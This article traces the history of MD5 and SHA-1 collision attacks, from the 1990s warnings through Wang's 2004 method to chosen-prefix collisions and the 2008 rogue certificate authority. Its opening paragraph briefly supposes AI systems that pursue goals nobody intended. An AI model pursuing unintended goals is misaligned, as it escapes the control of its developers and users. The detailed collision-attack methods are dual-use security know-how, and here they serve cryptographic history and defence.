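# MD5 and SHA-1 collision attacks and the slow retirement of broken hash functions

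## Hash functions, signatures and what a collision breaks

MD5 and SHA-1 are hash functions, public algorithms that turn a message of any length into a short value of fixed length, the digest. The cryptographer Ronald Rivest announced MD5 in 1991, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed SHA-1 in 1995. For years most digital signatures on the internet depended on one or the other. Researchers then learned to produce collisions, pairs of different messages with the same digest. They published the first MD5 collision in 2004 and the first SHA-1 collision in 2017, more than a decade after the first theoretical attack on SHA-1. Software makers and certificate issuers kept using both functions long after cryptographers advised against them. The reasons for that delay also interest people outside cryptography, such as anyone wondering how AI developers will respond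 to evidence that their systems pursue goals nobody intended.

A digest works like a fingerprint. Anyone who runs the function on the same file gets the same digest, but changing one letter gives a digest that looks unrelated. *Announcing the first SHA1 collision* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) lists browser security, code repositories and duplicate file detection among the everyday uses of hash functions.

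Collisions always exist, because there are more messages than digests. Bellare and Rogaway illustrate this with SHA-1, which has a 160-bit digest. Even if messages are limited to exactly 256 bits, there are 2^256 of them and only 2^160 digests, so an average of 2^96 messages share each digest. The security of a hash function therefore depends on nobody being able to find a collision.

### Three properties

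NIST expects three things of a hash function, which its page *Hash Functions* defines in a sentence each.

- Preimage resistance: given a digest, it is infeasible to find a message that produces it. A website that stores the digests of its users' passwords relies on this. A thief who copies the list can still guess at weak passwords, but cannot compute backwards from a digest to a password.
- Second preimage resistance: given a message, it is infeasible to find a different message with the same digest. A software publisher may post the digest of a program so that people who download a copy elsewhere can check it. To slip in a malicious version, an attacker has to match the digest of a file that somebody else wrote.
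- Collision resistance: it is infeasible to find any two different messages with the same digest. Signatures on contracts need this property, since an attacker may be the one who drafts the contract.

Rogaway and Shrimpton (2004), in *Cryptographic Hash-Function Basics*, split these ideas into seven formal definitions, but the informal versions are enough to follow the attacks on MD5 and SHA-1. A collision attack takes far less computation than a second preimage attack because the attacker chooses both messages, rather than having to match the hash of one fixed in advance.

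### The birthday bound

If a hash function has N possible digests and each is equally likely for a new message, an attacker trying to match one particular digest needs about N messages on average. An attacker who accepts any matching pair can compare each new message with all the earlier ones. After q messages there are q(q − 1)/2 pairs, each with a 1 in N chance of matching, so the expected number of matches is about q²/(2N), which reaches one half when q is the square root of N. The chance of having no match is about e^(−q²/(2N)), which falls to one half at q ≈ 1.18√N. With N = 365 this gives 23, the number of people in a room at which a shared birthday becomes more likely than not, which is why the search for any matching pair is called a birthday attack.

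A toy hash function with a 16-bit digest has N = 65,536 possible digests. The square root of N is 256, and about 300 messages give even odds of a collision. Matching a given digest takes 65,536 tries on average, or about 45,000 for even odds. Even odds require about the same number of comparisons in both cases, because 300 messages form about 45,000 pairs.

An n-bit digest has 2^n possible values, so finding a collision by brute force takes about 2^(n/2) evaluations of the function, and finding an input that matches a given digest takes about 2^n. Cryptographers call these attacks generic because they work on any hash function, however well designed.

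| Hash function | Digest length | Generic cost of a collision | Generic cost of matching a given digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy example | 16 bits | 2^8 | 2^16 |
| MD5 | 128 bits | 2^64 | 2^128 |
| SHA-1 | 160 bits | 2^80 | 2^160 |
| SHA-256 | 256 bits | 2^128 | 2^256 |

At a billion evaluations a second, one machine would need about 585 years for 2^64 evaluations and about 38 million years for 2^80. A large organisation with many machines could consider attempting 2^64, so a 128-bit digest would have looked short by now even if MD5 had no flaws.

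The work required by a generic attack is the upper limit on a hash function's security. Cryptographers consider the function broken once someone finds a method that takes less work, even if that method still needs far more computation than anyone can carry out. A function can therefore count as broken for years before anyone finds a collision. It can also be broken for one purpose and still usable for another. Dang (2012), in *Recommendation for Applications Using Approved Hash Algorithms*, rates a hash function for each use by the weakest property that the use requires. For signatures, that property is collision resistance, where SHA-1 provided less than 80 bits of security when NIST wanted 112. For HMAC, a way of authenticating messages with a shared secret key, the relevant property was preimage resistance, and SHA-1 was still strong enough.

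### Hashing block by block

MD5 and SHA-1 cannot take in a long message at once. Both follow the Merkle-Damgård construction, which works through the message in blocks of 512 bits. The function first pads the message to a whole number of blocks, and the padding includes the message's length. It then keeps a running state, of 128 bits in MD5 and 160 in SHA-1, and updates the state with each block by means of a fixed mixing step, the compression function f:

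- h₀ = a fixed, public starting value
- h₁ = f(h₀, first block)
- h₂ = f(h₁, second block), and so on to the last block
- digest = the final state

The state is the only information f receives about earlier blocks. If two messages of equal length differ in their first few blocks but have the same state after block k, and all their later blocks are identical, then f receives the same inputs for each later block and produces the same states. The padding also matches because the lengths are equal. Two messages that collide at a block boundary therefore still collide after anyone appends the same ending to both.

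*MD5 considered harmful today* (Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with a pair of certificates and lists all their intermediate states. Each signed part fills 15 blocks. The two certificates' states differ after each of the first ten blocks, agree after the eleventh, and stay equal to the end.

Putting the same text in front of two colliding messages, however, breaks the collision, because it changes the state from which the colliding blocks start. An attacker has to choose the opening first and then compute colliding blocks for it. This turned out to be a mild restriction, because the MD5 method that Xiaoyun Wang and Hongbo Yu presented in 2004 works from any starting state. The attacker needs to compute only a short run of random-looking data, and everything after it can be ordinary content. The ability to append text is not itself the flaw, since SHA-256 has the same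 block structure, but it makes a collision more useful.

### Signatures and certificates

To sign a document, the signer's software computes the document's digest and applies the signer's private key to it. To verify the signature, the recipient's software recomputes the digest and checks it against the signature with the signer's public key. The signature depends on the document only through its digest, so if two documents have the same digest, a signature on one is also valid on the other. An attacker can copy the signature from one to the other without learning the private key.

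Hoffman and Schneier (2005), in *Attacks on Cryptographic Hashes in Internet Protocols*, give the standard example. A contractor prepares two colliding messages, one promising $10 for a job and the other $10,000. The customer signs the $10 version. The contractor does the work, attaches the signature to the $10,000 version and demands payment. Hoffman and Schneier did not think this would succeed in court if the customer had kept the original. Two messages with the same digest do not arise by accident, so the pair would point to fraud by whoever drafted them. This defence depends on a person examining both documents, which does not happen with most signatures on the internet.

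Website certificates matter most here. When a browser connects to a bank, it must check that the public key it receives belongs to the bank, not to someone intercepting the traffic. A certificate is a signed statement that binds a name, such as the bank's web address, to a public key. It also has a serial number, a validity period and a flag that marks whether its holder may sign further certificates. A certificate authority (CA), an organisation that checks whether the applicant controls the name, signs the certificate. Browsers and operating systems ship with a list of CAs whose signatures they accept. Firefox 3, current in 2008, came with 135 CA certificates, according to the slides from Sotirov and colleagues' talk that year.

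To get a certificate, a site's owner generates a key pair and sends a certificate authority (CA) a request with the site's name and public key. The CA checks the applicant, adds the fields it controls, signs the result and sends it back. When a browser receives the certificate, it checks the signature against its list of trusted CAs, either directly or through a chain of intermediate CAs, and shows a padlock if the check succeeds. The applicant therefore supplies much of the text that the CA signs, which is what a collision attack requires. Because any CA on the list can issue a certificate for any site, a careless CA endangers even sites that have never dealt with it.

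Hoffman and Schneier examined seven common uses of hash functions and concluded that collisions threatened only two, signatures on messages and signatures in certificates, and those only in limited circumstances. Their list held up fairly well, with one large qualification. *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, by Leurent and Peyrin, cites later work in which collisions also break the opening handshake of secure connections, if an attacker can generate them extremely quickly.

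### Identical-prefix and chosen-prefix collisions

What a forger can do depends on how much of the colliding messages they can choose. In an identical-prefix collision, the two messages begin with the same data, differ in a few computed blocks, and may then share an ending. The forger chooses the shared parts but has little control over the differing blocks, which look random.

A collision between two files that share an opening and differ only in random-looking data is nearly useless for attacking certificates. Public keys look random anyway, so the differing data can go there, and in 2005 Arjen Lenstra, Benne de Weger and Xiaoyun Wang built two certificates with the same signature and different keys. But the name comes before the key, in the shared opening, so both certificates named the same holder. Hoffman and Schneier could think of no real-world case in which that would benefit an attacker.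 Such collisions are more useful in document formats that can run instructions. A forger can put two texts into both files, with an instruction to display one or the other depending on the differing data. Each file still contains the text it does not show, so anybody who inspects the raw data can find it.

In a chosen-prefix collision, the forger picks two different prefixes and computes different blocks to append to each, so that both reach the same hash state. Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) demonstrated this in *Chosen-Prefix Collisions for MD5 and Colliding X.509 Certificates for Different Identities* with two certificates that had identical signatures, one in the name of Arjen K. Lenstra and the other in the name of Marc Stevens. They ran the CA themselves and admitted that they had not yet found a truly convincing attack. But a forger could now request a certificate in one name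 and move its signature to a certificate in another.

The method also works on files other than certificates. An attacker can make a harmless program collide with a malicious one, and the file submitted for signing contains no trace of the malicious code. On their web page *Chosen-prefix collisions*, the same three researchers describe a fake prophecy, an idea they credit to John Kelsey and Tadayoshi Kohno. The prophet writes three predictions for a football match, a win for each side and a draw, and makes all three collide. He publishes their shared digest before the match and the correct prediction afterwards.

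Chosen-prefix collisions are harder to find than identical-prefix ones. At the end of 2008, an identical-prefix collision for MD5 took less than a second on a PC, while a chosen-prefix collision took about a day on a PC and a games console. A defender who hears that a hash function has "a collision" needs to know which kind, because chosen-prefix collisions can follow identical-prefix ones by several years, during which the function may appear safe.

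### Stop issuing, stop accepting

Retiring a hash function takes two decisions, usually by different organisations. Signers such as CAs can stop issuing signatures made with it, and verifiers such as browser makers can stop accepting them. In NIST's *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, Barker and Roginsky (2019) call an algorithm "disallowed" when nobody may use it to protect new data, and reserve "legacy use" for processing data that is already protected, for example by verifying an old signature. Legacy use carries a risk that grows with time. In its September 2012 policy, NIST said that federal agencies should stop generating signatures with SHA-1 but could go on verifying old ones.

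A contract signed with SHA-1 in 2003 may still need checking. A collision attack is not enough to forge it, because the forger would need a second preimage of a document that already exists. Stevens and colleagues stressed the same limit for MD5 certificates in 2007, saying that, as far as they knew, nobody could forge an existing certificate unless its maker had crafted it for that purpose.

Someone relying on a certificate cannot tell a crafted one from a legitimate one. If a forger obtained a colliding pair last year and the certificate authority (CA) stops using MD5 today, the forged certificate's signature is still valid. Its dates cannot show when it was made, since the forger wrote them. The CA cannot readily revoke it because it has never seen it. In 2008 browsers looked in the certificate for the address of the revocation service, and the certificate that Sotirov and colleagues forged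 had no such address. When asked whether somebody had already carried out their attack in secret, they answered that there was no way to tell.

A website also cannot protect its visitors by buying a better certificate, because the forger presents a false certificate in its place and the browser never checks the genuine one. Ending the use of MD5 to sign certificates prevents new forgeries, but only once every CA the browser trusts has stopped. A browser that refuses all MD5 signatures rejects both old and new forgeries, including undiscovered ones. Accepting a weak hash function is unsafe even if it is rarely used. Leurent and Peyrin observe that, in secure connections, an attacker in the middle can force two parties to use SHA-1 as long as both still allow it.

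Refusing old signatures is also the more disruptive half of retiring a hash function, because it affects honest sites first. In 2008, Sotirov and colleagues collected about 30,000 certificates from CAs that Firefox accepted, and about 9,000 of them had MD5 signatures. A browser that refused MD5 that year would have shown warnings for roughly three in ten of those sites.

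## From the first MD5 warnings to the first collisions, 1991 to 2006

Rivest designed MD5 to replace MD4, a hash function he had introduced in 1990. MD4 was very fast on the 32-bit processors of the time, and he worried that people were adopting it before anyone had examined it enough. In *The MD5 Message-Digest Algorithm*, Rivest (1992) described MD4 as "at the edge" of what a cryptanalyst might break, and accepted a slightly slower function in exchange for a wider security margin. He meant MD5 for digital signatures. He conjectured that finding a collision would take about 2^64 operations and finding a message with a given digest about 2^128. Generic attacks on any 128-bit hash function take about that many operations, so he was in effect conjecturing that no shortcut exists. He added that such a new algorithm needed further analysis, and the first result came a year later.

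### One step of MD5

The compression function keeps its 128-bit state in four registers of 32 bits each and splits each 512-bit block into sixteen 32-bit words, X[0] to X[15]. It then runs 64 steps, in four rounds of 16. Each step computes one new register value from the previous four. If Q[i] is the value that step i produces, then

Q[i] = Q[i−1] + ((Q[i−4] + Φ(Q[i−1], Q[i−2], Q[i−3]) + X[k] + T[i]) <<< s)

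The additions drop any carry out of the top bit. T[i] is a fixed constant, and "<<< s" rotates the bits s places to the left, so bits that leave the top return at the bottom. Φ works on each bit position separately and changes from round to round. In round 1, each bit of Q[i−1] selects the matching bit of Q[i−2] if it is 1 and of Q[i−3] if it is 0. In round 3, Φ is the exclusive or (XOR) of its inputs, so flipping one input bit always flips the output bit. Every round uses all sixteen words in a different order. After step 64, the function adds the registers' starting values to their final values to produce the new state.

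A change in one message word normally spreads through the whole state within a few steps, which cryptographers call the avalanche effect. Rivest made two of his six changes to MD4 to speed up this effect. To produce a collision, an attacker has to introduce a difference into the message and then stop or reverse its spread before the last step.

### Collisions in the compression function, 1993 and 1996

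At Eurocrypt 1993, Bert den Boer and Antoon Bosselaers presented an attack on MD5's compression function, published as *Collisions for the compression function of MD5* (1994). They ran a single message block from two starting states that differed in four bits. Finding a block and a pair of states that gave the same output took about 2^16 operations, which a computer today can do in a fraction of a second. Cryptographers call this a pseudo-collision. It is no use to a forger, because the two messages are identical and MD5 always starts from the same state.

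RSA Data Security, the company behind MD5, replied quickly. On 23 April 1993 two of its researchers, Kaliski and Robshaw (1993), told developers of secure email in *On "Pseudocollisions" in the MD5 Message-Digest Algorithm* that they saw no way to extend the attack to real collisions, and that it was reasonable to believe MD5 remained secure. Three days later Galvin (1993) forwarded their note to a mailing list on the security of network management software. Kaliski and Robshaw were right about the attack, but it had removed one reason for trusting MD5. Merkle and Damgård had proved that if nobody can find collisions in the compression function, including collisions from different starting states, then nobody can find them in the full hash function. Dobbertin (1996) pointed out in *The Status of MD5 After a Recent Attack* that this theorem no longer supported MD5 after 1993.

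Hans Dobbertin worked at the German Information Security Agency, and in 1995 he had broken MD4 completely. His 1996 attack on MD5 used one starting state and two different blocks, which is much closer to a real collision. In the notation of the previous section, with f for the compression function, s for a state and x for a block:

- Den Boer and Bosselaers: f(s₁, x) = f(s₂, x)
- Dobbertin: f(s, x) = f(s, x′), for a state s that comes out of the attack
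- A collision in MD5 itself: f(h₀, x) = f(h₀, x′), where h₀ is MD5's fixed starting state

Dobbertin's two blocks differed by a single bit, in the word X[14], which MD5 uses at steps 15, 26, 36 and 51. He arranged for the difference introduced at step 15 to cancel at step 26, so that the two computations matched until step 36, and for the difference introduced at step 36 to cancel at step 51. Each cancellation required solving a system of equations in the register values, and the hard part was solving both systems with the same sixteen message words. His program took about ten hours on a Pentium PC. It first found suitable values for the middle of the computation and then worked backwards to the starting state, so he could not choose that state in advance. Dobbertin wrote that making it equal h₀ would need "hard additional cryptanalytic work", but he expected that somebody could do it.

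Dobbertin advised developers to stop building MD5 into signature schemes and other applications that need collision resistance, and recommended SHA-1 or RIPEMD-160 instead. Dobbertin, Bosselaers and Preneel (1996) had proposed RIPEMD-160 that April because of recent progress in attacking MD4-type hash functions. Boudewijn Visser, a physicist at Delft, explained the result to users of the email encryption program PGP, and wrote in *Collisions in the MD5 compression function* that he thought newer versions of the program should replace MD5.

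RSA Laboratories gave its official advice on 12 November 1996 in *On Recent Results for MD2, MD4 and MD5*. Robshaw (1996) wrote that collisions for full MD5 "might soon be found" and that new applications should not rely on its collision resistance. But he advised vendors to upgrade existing products "when practical and convenient", which they could probably do in their normal release cycle. Where speed or installed equipment made a change unattractive, they should check that the application did not need collision resistance or that the known attacks did not apply to it. He also said that existing signatures were not at risk, since forging one would take a second preimage.

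This was sound cryptographic advice, but it included no deadline. The expected collisions did not appear for eight years, so a vendor who had put off the change in 1996 would have had no reason to regret it in 2003.

### The announcement of August 2004

Xiaoyun Wang, Dengguo Feng, Xuejia Lai and Hongbo Yu announced collisions for MD5 and several related functions at the Crypto conference in August 2004. In their first version, they had read MD5's starting values in the wrong byte order, because the specification lists the lowest byte first. On 16 August, Rescorla (2004) reported in *A collision in MD5'* that the messages collided only in a variant of MD5 with the wrong starting values. He saw nothing special about the correct values and expected the attack to work with them too.

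Rose (2004), who attended the conference session, reports in *MD5 collisions?* that Wang's team produced two new collisions for the real MD5 overnight, in contact with colleagues in China. Dobbertin's attack had not worked from MD5's fixed starting state. Wang's method worked from any starting state, so her team overcame the same obstacle in one night.

The short 2004 paper listed the differences between the colliding messages but barely explained how the team had found them. Hirshman (2007), in *Further Musings on the Wang et al. MD5 Collision*, called it "obscure and elliptical". Wang and Yu described the full method in *How to Break MD5 and Other Hash Functions*. Schneider (2005) alerted a cryptography mailing list to that paper on 11 March 2005.

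### How Wang's attack works

The attacker first fixes the difference between the two messages. In the first block of the second message, X[4] and X[14] are each larger by 2^31, X[11] is larger by 2^15, and the other thirteen words are the same. Adding 2^31 to a 32-bit number flips only its top bit, because any carry past that bit is discarded. Two differences of 2^31 therefore cancel when the function adds them. The attacker chooses these three words for their effect in round 3.

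Suppose the registers are the same for both messages just before step 35. That step adds X[11], which makes the sum inside the outer brackets 2^15 larger for the second message, and then rotates the sum by 16 places. With bits numbered from 0 to 31, if bit 15 of the first message's sum is 0, the addition changes it to 1 and affects no other bit. The rotation then moves that bit to position 31, so the new register value differs by exactly 2^31. If bit 15 is 1, the addition carries into bit 16, which the rotation moves to the bottom of the register, creating an unwanted difference in the lowest bits. The attacker therefore needs bit 15 to be 0, which happens by chance half the time.

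The next steps then follow without any luck:

- Step 36 uses X[14]. One input to the XOR has a flipped top bit, so its output differs by 2^31. X[14] adds another 2^31, and the two cancel. The step finally adds Q[35], so the new register differs by 2^31 as well.
- Step 37 uses an unchanged word. Two inputs to the XOR have flipped top bits, and they cancel. The new register again inherits 2^31 from the one before.
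- Step 38 uses X[4]. All three inputs to the XOR have flipped top bits, which gives an output difference of 2^31, and X[4] cancels it.
- From step 39 to step 48, all four registers differ in the top bit only. At each step the difference in the oldest register cancels the difference from the XOR.

So the avalanche never starts in round 3, and the attacker has to satisfy only one condition, on one bit, for the whole round. Round 4 uses a different Φ, and most of its steps require the top bits of two registers to be equal (or, at some steps, unequal). At step 62, X[11] enters for the last time, and a rotation by 10 places turns its difference of 2^15 into 2^25. After step 64, one register differs by 2^31 and the other three by 2^31 + 2^25.

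A complete plan of this sort, giving the intended difference after each of the 64 steps, is called a differential path. The hard part of Wang's path comes early, starting when X[4] introduces the first difference at step 5. Steps 27 to 34 use none of the three altered words, so the registers can agree before step 35 only if they already agree after step 26. All the differences must therefore spread and be removed within 22 steps. The switch in round 1 helps because an attacker who controls the switching bit can make it select an unchanged input and discard a changed one.

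Rose first wondered why nobody else had thought of the attack, but later explained what made it difficult. The attacker has to track both the arithmetic difference between two values and the exact bits that differ, and has to set bits so that carries happen only where the path needs them. Stevens (2012), in *Attacks on hash functions and applications*, represents these differences with signed binary digits, which show whether each bit stays the same, rises from 0 to 1 or falls from 1 to 0.

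The path holds only if hundreds of register bits have the right values. Wang and Yu published a list of these "sufficient conditions", though Yajima and Shimoyama (2005) found that it was incomplete and that the first block needed at least four more. Trying random messages until one met them all would be hopeless. Wang's team used a technique they called message modification. In round 1 each step uses a message word for the first time, so the attacker can choose the register value first, with all its bits as the path requires, and then solve the step for the word that produces it:

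X[k] = ((Q[i] − Q[i−1]) >>> s) − Q[i−4] − Φ(Q[i−1], Q[i−2], Q[i−3]) − T[i]

Here ">>> s" rotates to the right. This meets every condition in the first 16 steps with almost no computation. From step 17 the message words are reused, so changing one to fix a later condition disturbs round 1. Wang and Yu could still fix some later conditions by changing several words together so that their effects on round 1 cancelled out. The rest had to be met by chance. Sasaki, Naito and colleagues reported in *Improved Collision Attack on MD5* (2005) that 37 conditions remained in the original attack, so the search took about 2^37 attempts. Rivest had conjectured 2^64, about 134 million times as many.

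The first block leaves the two states slightly different, and a second block removes that difference. The message words in the second block differ in the same way as before, except that X[11] is now smaller by 2^15. Its 64 steps therefore end with a difference of 2^31 in one register and 2^31 − 2^25 in the others. The compression function then adds the starting values, which the first block left differing by 2^31 in that same register and 2^31 + 2^25 in the others. The two differences in each register add up to zero modulo 2^32, so the states become equal. Dobbertin had tried to cancel every difference within one block, whereas Wang's path could leave a small one for the next block to cancel.

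### From a supercomputer to a notebook

Wang's team, using an IBM P690 supercomputer, needed about an hour to find a first block and then about five minutes to find each matching second block. In early March 2005, a few days before their full method became public, the Czech cryptographer Vlastimil Klima published his own in *Finding MD5 Collisions* (2005). He found a complete collision in eight hours on an ordinary notebook computer, and warned against continuing to use MD5. A 13 March blog post on Financial Cryptography, *How to Break MD5 and Other Hash Functions* (2005), reported that he expected combining the two methods to make the search faster still.

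Much of the later progress came from reducing the number of conditions left to chance, since each one removed halves the work. Sasaki and colleagues credited Klima with cutting the number from 37 to 33, and cut it to 29 themselves. Klima (2006), in *Tunnels in Hash Functions*, then found a way to reuse partial successes. An attacker who has satisfied all the conditions up to step 24 would otherwise lose a lot of work if a later condition failed. A tunnel is a set of bits that the attacker can change without disturbing the earlier conditions.

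One tunnel uses the register value Q[9]. Φ takes Q[9] as an input at steps 11 and 12, but its output does not depend on a given bit of Q[9] if the corresponding switching bit is 0 at step 11 and 1 at step 12. The attacker can flip such a bit and keep all the other register values in round 1 unchanged by adjusting only X[8], X[9] and X[12]. None of these words appears again until step 25, so the conditions up to step 24 still hold. With n such bits, one partial success gives the attacker 2^n candidates to test against the remaining conditions.

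| Date | Who | Machine | Time for an MD5 collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2004 | Wang's team | IBM P690 supercomputer | About an hour, then minutes for each further one |
| March 2005 | Klima | Notebook, 1.6 GHz | 8 hours |
| March 2006 | Marc Stevens | PC | Typically a minute |
| March 2006 | Klima, with tunnels | Notebook, 1.6 GHz | 31 seconds on average |
| April 2006 | Klima, with tunnels | PC, 3.2 GHz | 17 seconds on average |

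Stevens was then a master's student. His supervisor, de Weger (2006), announced Stevens's result in *MD5 collisions in one minute* and linked to the software. From then on, anyone with a PC could download it and make MD5 collisions.

### Are random-looking collisions harmless?

Wang's method gave identical-prefix collisions, and it was hard to see how two files that differed only within 128 bytes of noise could mean different things. In December 2004 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky, posting under the nickname Effugas, studied the practical consequences in *MD5 To Be Considered Harmful Someday*. The paper described the colliding blocks as "doppelganger" blocks that an attacker could swap for each other anywhere in a file without changing its digest, and called the attack "pretty limited" from an applied point of view.

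There was already reason to doubt that this would last. Swimmer and Poritz (2004) reminded readers of the trade magazine *Virus Bulletin* that by 1995 Dobbertin had found meaningful collisions for MD4 in seconds of computing time. Others thought MD5 was already dangerous. Machek (2004), in *MD5 To Be Considered Harmful Today*, answered Kaminsky with a story of contract fraud, in which a woman willing to sell her horse, which has a bad back, for about $1,300 is surprised when a friend offers her $14,000.

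Kaminsky and Ondrej Mikle built pairs of programs with the same MD5 digest that behaved differently. Each program contained both behaviours and used the colliding data to choose between them. Magnus Daum and Stefan Lucks wanted an example that would convince people without technical training. Lucks (2005) announced it on 2 June 2005 in *Collisions for hash functions* as something to show "to your boss or your management", to customers and to children.

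In the story that Daum and Lucks (2005), in *Hash Collisions (The Poisoned Message Attack)*, tell, Alice asks her boss to sign a letter of recommendation. He reads it on his screen and signs. She then moves his signature to another file with the same digest, an order that gives her access to secret documents. Both files are in PostScript, a language for describing printed pages that can also carry out simple instructions. Rechberger, in *Cryptanalysis of iterated hash functions*, summarises the construction. If S₁ and S₂ are the colliding data and T₁ and T₂ the two letters, then

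- the first file compares S₁ with S₂, finds them different and displays T₂
- the second file compares S₂ with S₂, finds them equal and displays T₁

The two files are identical except for the first piece of data. The letters come after the colliding blocks, so the same collision works for any two texts. *A Note on the Practical Value* finds that PDF documents and TIFF images also allow this kind of reuse to some extent, although PostScript suits it particularly well.

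In the mailing list thread that followed, Eric Rescorla, who had checked the first collisions the year before, called the letters a clever idea but objected to them (Rescorla, 2005). De Weger (2005) conceded that the boss is technically signing a program, but he still found the example more convincing than the earlier ones, because most people think of a PostScript or Word file as a fixed document. He also admitted that anyone who opened the file in a text editor would see the trick at once. Lucks had told him that they might be able to disguise the code, but de Weger thought this would fool only a superficial auditor.

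Both sides had a point. An expert would catch Alice, but people who sign documents rarely look at the raw file.

### Two certificates with one signature

In March 2005, Lenstra, Wang and de Weger replied differently, with a pair of certificates that had the noise inside their public keys, so there was no hidden text for a text editor to reveal. The hard part was turning the noise into working keys.

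A public key for RSA, the most common signature method at the time, consists mainly of a large number n that is the product of two secret primes. Whoever knows the primes can sign. Two colliding random-looking strings are almost certainly useless as keys, because nobody can factor them. The three researchers used the colliding blocks, 1,024 bits long, as only the first half of each n, and looked for a second half that would work for both. They picked two primes p₁ and p₂ of roughly 512 bits. The Chinese remainder theorem let them compute endings that made the first number divisible by p₁ and the second by p₂. They tried one ending after another until both quotients were prime too. This gave them two working 2,048-bit keys that differed only in the colliding blocks. The certificates were otherwise identical, so one CA signature was valid for both.

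This disproved the claim that collisions could not occur in well-formed data. It also meant that a CA's signature on a certificate no longer showed that the CA had seen the key inside it. The attack was still of little use to a criminal, because both certificates named the same holder and the same person had to create both keys. Impersonating a bank would require a chosen-prefix collision.

### The advice of 2005

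Lenstra, then at Bell Laboratories, had already advised using SHA-256 in all new designs "until further notice" in *Further progress in hashing cryptanalysis*, dated 26 February 2005. He also advised owners of systems with MD5 or SHA-1 to confirm that those systems needed only second preimage resistance, and CAs to stop using MD5 in certificates unless someone had verified that adequate safeguards were in place. He included SHA-1 because Wang had announced an attack on it that month. The attack complicated the advice that Dobbertin and RSA Laboratories had both given in 1996, which was to move from MD5 to SHA-1.

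At NIST's hash function workshop that autumn, nicknamed the "Halloween Hash Bash", one talk presented the original version of the fake prophecy. In *Herding Hash Functions and the Nostradamus Attack*, Kelsey and Kohno (2005) described a prophet who publishes an MD5 digest a year before he writes the text, rather than preparing a few colliding predictions. He does extensive computation in advance so that he can later find an ending that brings almost any text to the published digest. For a 128-bit digest, the work is about 2^87, which made the trick impractical.

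Hoffman and Schneier, writing for internet engineers in the same year, were less worried about certificates, and Lenstra's exception for systems with adequate safeguards allowed CAs to agree with them. In 2005, a CA could examine the published attacks and reasonably say that they threatened none of its customers, and some CAs were still signing with MD5 in 2008.

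## The forged certificate authority of 2008

The colliding certificates of 2005 had to name the same holder because Wang's method starts both messages from the same hash state. Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger removed that restriction with chosen-prefix collisions. *Target collisions and colliding certificates with different identities* (De Weger, 2006) announced their first one on 23 October 2006, and they published the full method in 2007. In November 2008 they and four colleagues used a faster version to forge a certificate that made them a certificate authority (CA), so every common browser would trust a certificate they issued for any website.

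### Joining two different prefixes

After MD5 has processed a forger's two prefixes, the resulting hash states are unrelated. A plain birthday search for data that makes them equal would take about 2^64 evaluations. The 2007 method uses a smaller birthday search to make the states partly match, then removes the remaining difference with specially built blocks.

Call MD5's four registers a, b, c and d, and write δa for the difference between the two messages' values of a, and likewise for the others. The forger pads the prefixes to equal length, leaves the last 96 bits of a block free, and tries values for those bits until

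δa = 0 and δb = δc = δd

These three conditions on 32-bit numbers total 96 bits, so by the birthday bound the search should take about 2^48 evaluations. Half of the matches are useless because they pair two inputs that begin with the same prefix, which raises the estimate to about 2^49.

One number remains, the common value of δb, δc and δd. It can be written as powers of two added and subtracted, and each further pair of blocks removes one of them. The two blocks in a pair are identical except in the word X[11], where they differ by one power of two, 2^(q−10). The forger builds them so that the registers agree from the middle of the computation until step 62, where, as in Wang's attack, X[11] enters for the last time. The rotation turns its difference into 2^q, and the last two steps carry it into two more registers, so three registers differ by 2^q and the fourth does not differ. When MD5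 adds the starting values, δb, δc and δd all change by the same amount and δa stays at zero, which is why the birthday search looks for that pattern.

For example, if the common difference is 2^20 − 2^7 + 2^3, one pair of blocks subtracts 2^20 from it, a second adds 2^7 and a third subtracts 2^3, which makes the states equal. Cryptographers call these near-collision blocks because each pair on its own leaves the two states close but not equal.

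Wang's second block also cancelled a difference, but her team had designed the first block to leave that difference. In a chosen-prefix attack, the difference is whatever the birthday search produces, and each pair of blocks starts from new states, so every pair needs its own differential path. The main contribution of Stevens and colleagues in 2007 was an automated way to construct these paths.

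Their example needed eight pairs of blocks. They estimated that the method usually takes 2^50 evaluations, nearly all in the birthday search, but the example took about 2^52 because of extra requirements and bad luck. The computation ran for about six months on up to 1,200 machines, some in a university cluster and some in people's homes.

### Why a real CA seemed safe

A commercial CA presented two obstacles that the three researchers had not faced with the CA they ran themselves. The eight near-collision blocks, plus the data needed to complete a working key around them, made the RSA keys 8,192 bits long, but some CAs accepted no more than 2,048 bits. The serial number and validity period were a worse problem, because they come before the key in a certificate and the CA fills them in after it receives the request. The forger has to know every bit of the prefix before starting the collision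 search, so both fields must be guessed, and a wrong guess about either wastes the whole computation.

Stevens, Sotirov and colleagues write in *Short Chosen-Prefix Collisions for MD5 and the Creation of a Rogue CA* that predicting these fields a day in advance "sounded preposterous", so nobody had a reason to work on shorter keys. They write that some CAs kept using MD5 because they thought the obstacles were too high, and others because they did not know of the danger.

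One government did react to the 2007 certificates. *Colliding X.509 Certificates for Different Identities* reports that Werner Schindler of the BSI, Germany's information security office, confirmed that the country changed its catalogue of signature algorithms because of them. By the end of 2008, German signature law required random serial numbers in the "qualified" certificates that CAs signed with SHA-1.

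### A CA with a counter

The 2008 project began with two Americans, David Molnar and Jacob Appelbaum. Alexander Sotirov, an independent security researcher, told a security mailing list the day after the announcement that the two had noticed that a CA called RapidSSL still used MD5, and had the idea of forging a CA certificate instead of one for a single website. They discussed it with Sotirov in July. The three realised that they needed chosen-prefix collisions and contacted the Europeans.

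A CA's own certificate does not show which hash function the CA uses to sign customers' certificates, so Sotirov and colleagues spent a week collecting more than 100,000 certificates from websites. About 30,000 came from CAs that Firefox accepted, and about 9,000 of those had MD5 signatures. They identified six CAs that had signed with MD5 during 2008: RapidSSL, its free trial service FreeSSL, TC TrustCenter, RSA Data Security, Thawte and VeriSign's Japanese branch. RapidSSL had issued 97% of the MD5 certificates. It belonged to VeriSign, as did most of the others.

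RapidSSL was a suitable target because its certificates were predictable, rather than because of its size. Most certificates in the collection had serial numbers that looked random, but RapidSSL and FreeSSL numbered theirs in sequence. RapidSSL's system was also fully automatic and issued each certificate exactly six seconds after the customer clicked the last button. The validity period began at that second and ran for a year and a day, so the team could choose when it started by clicking six seconds earlier.

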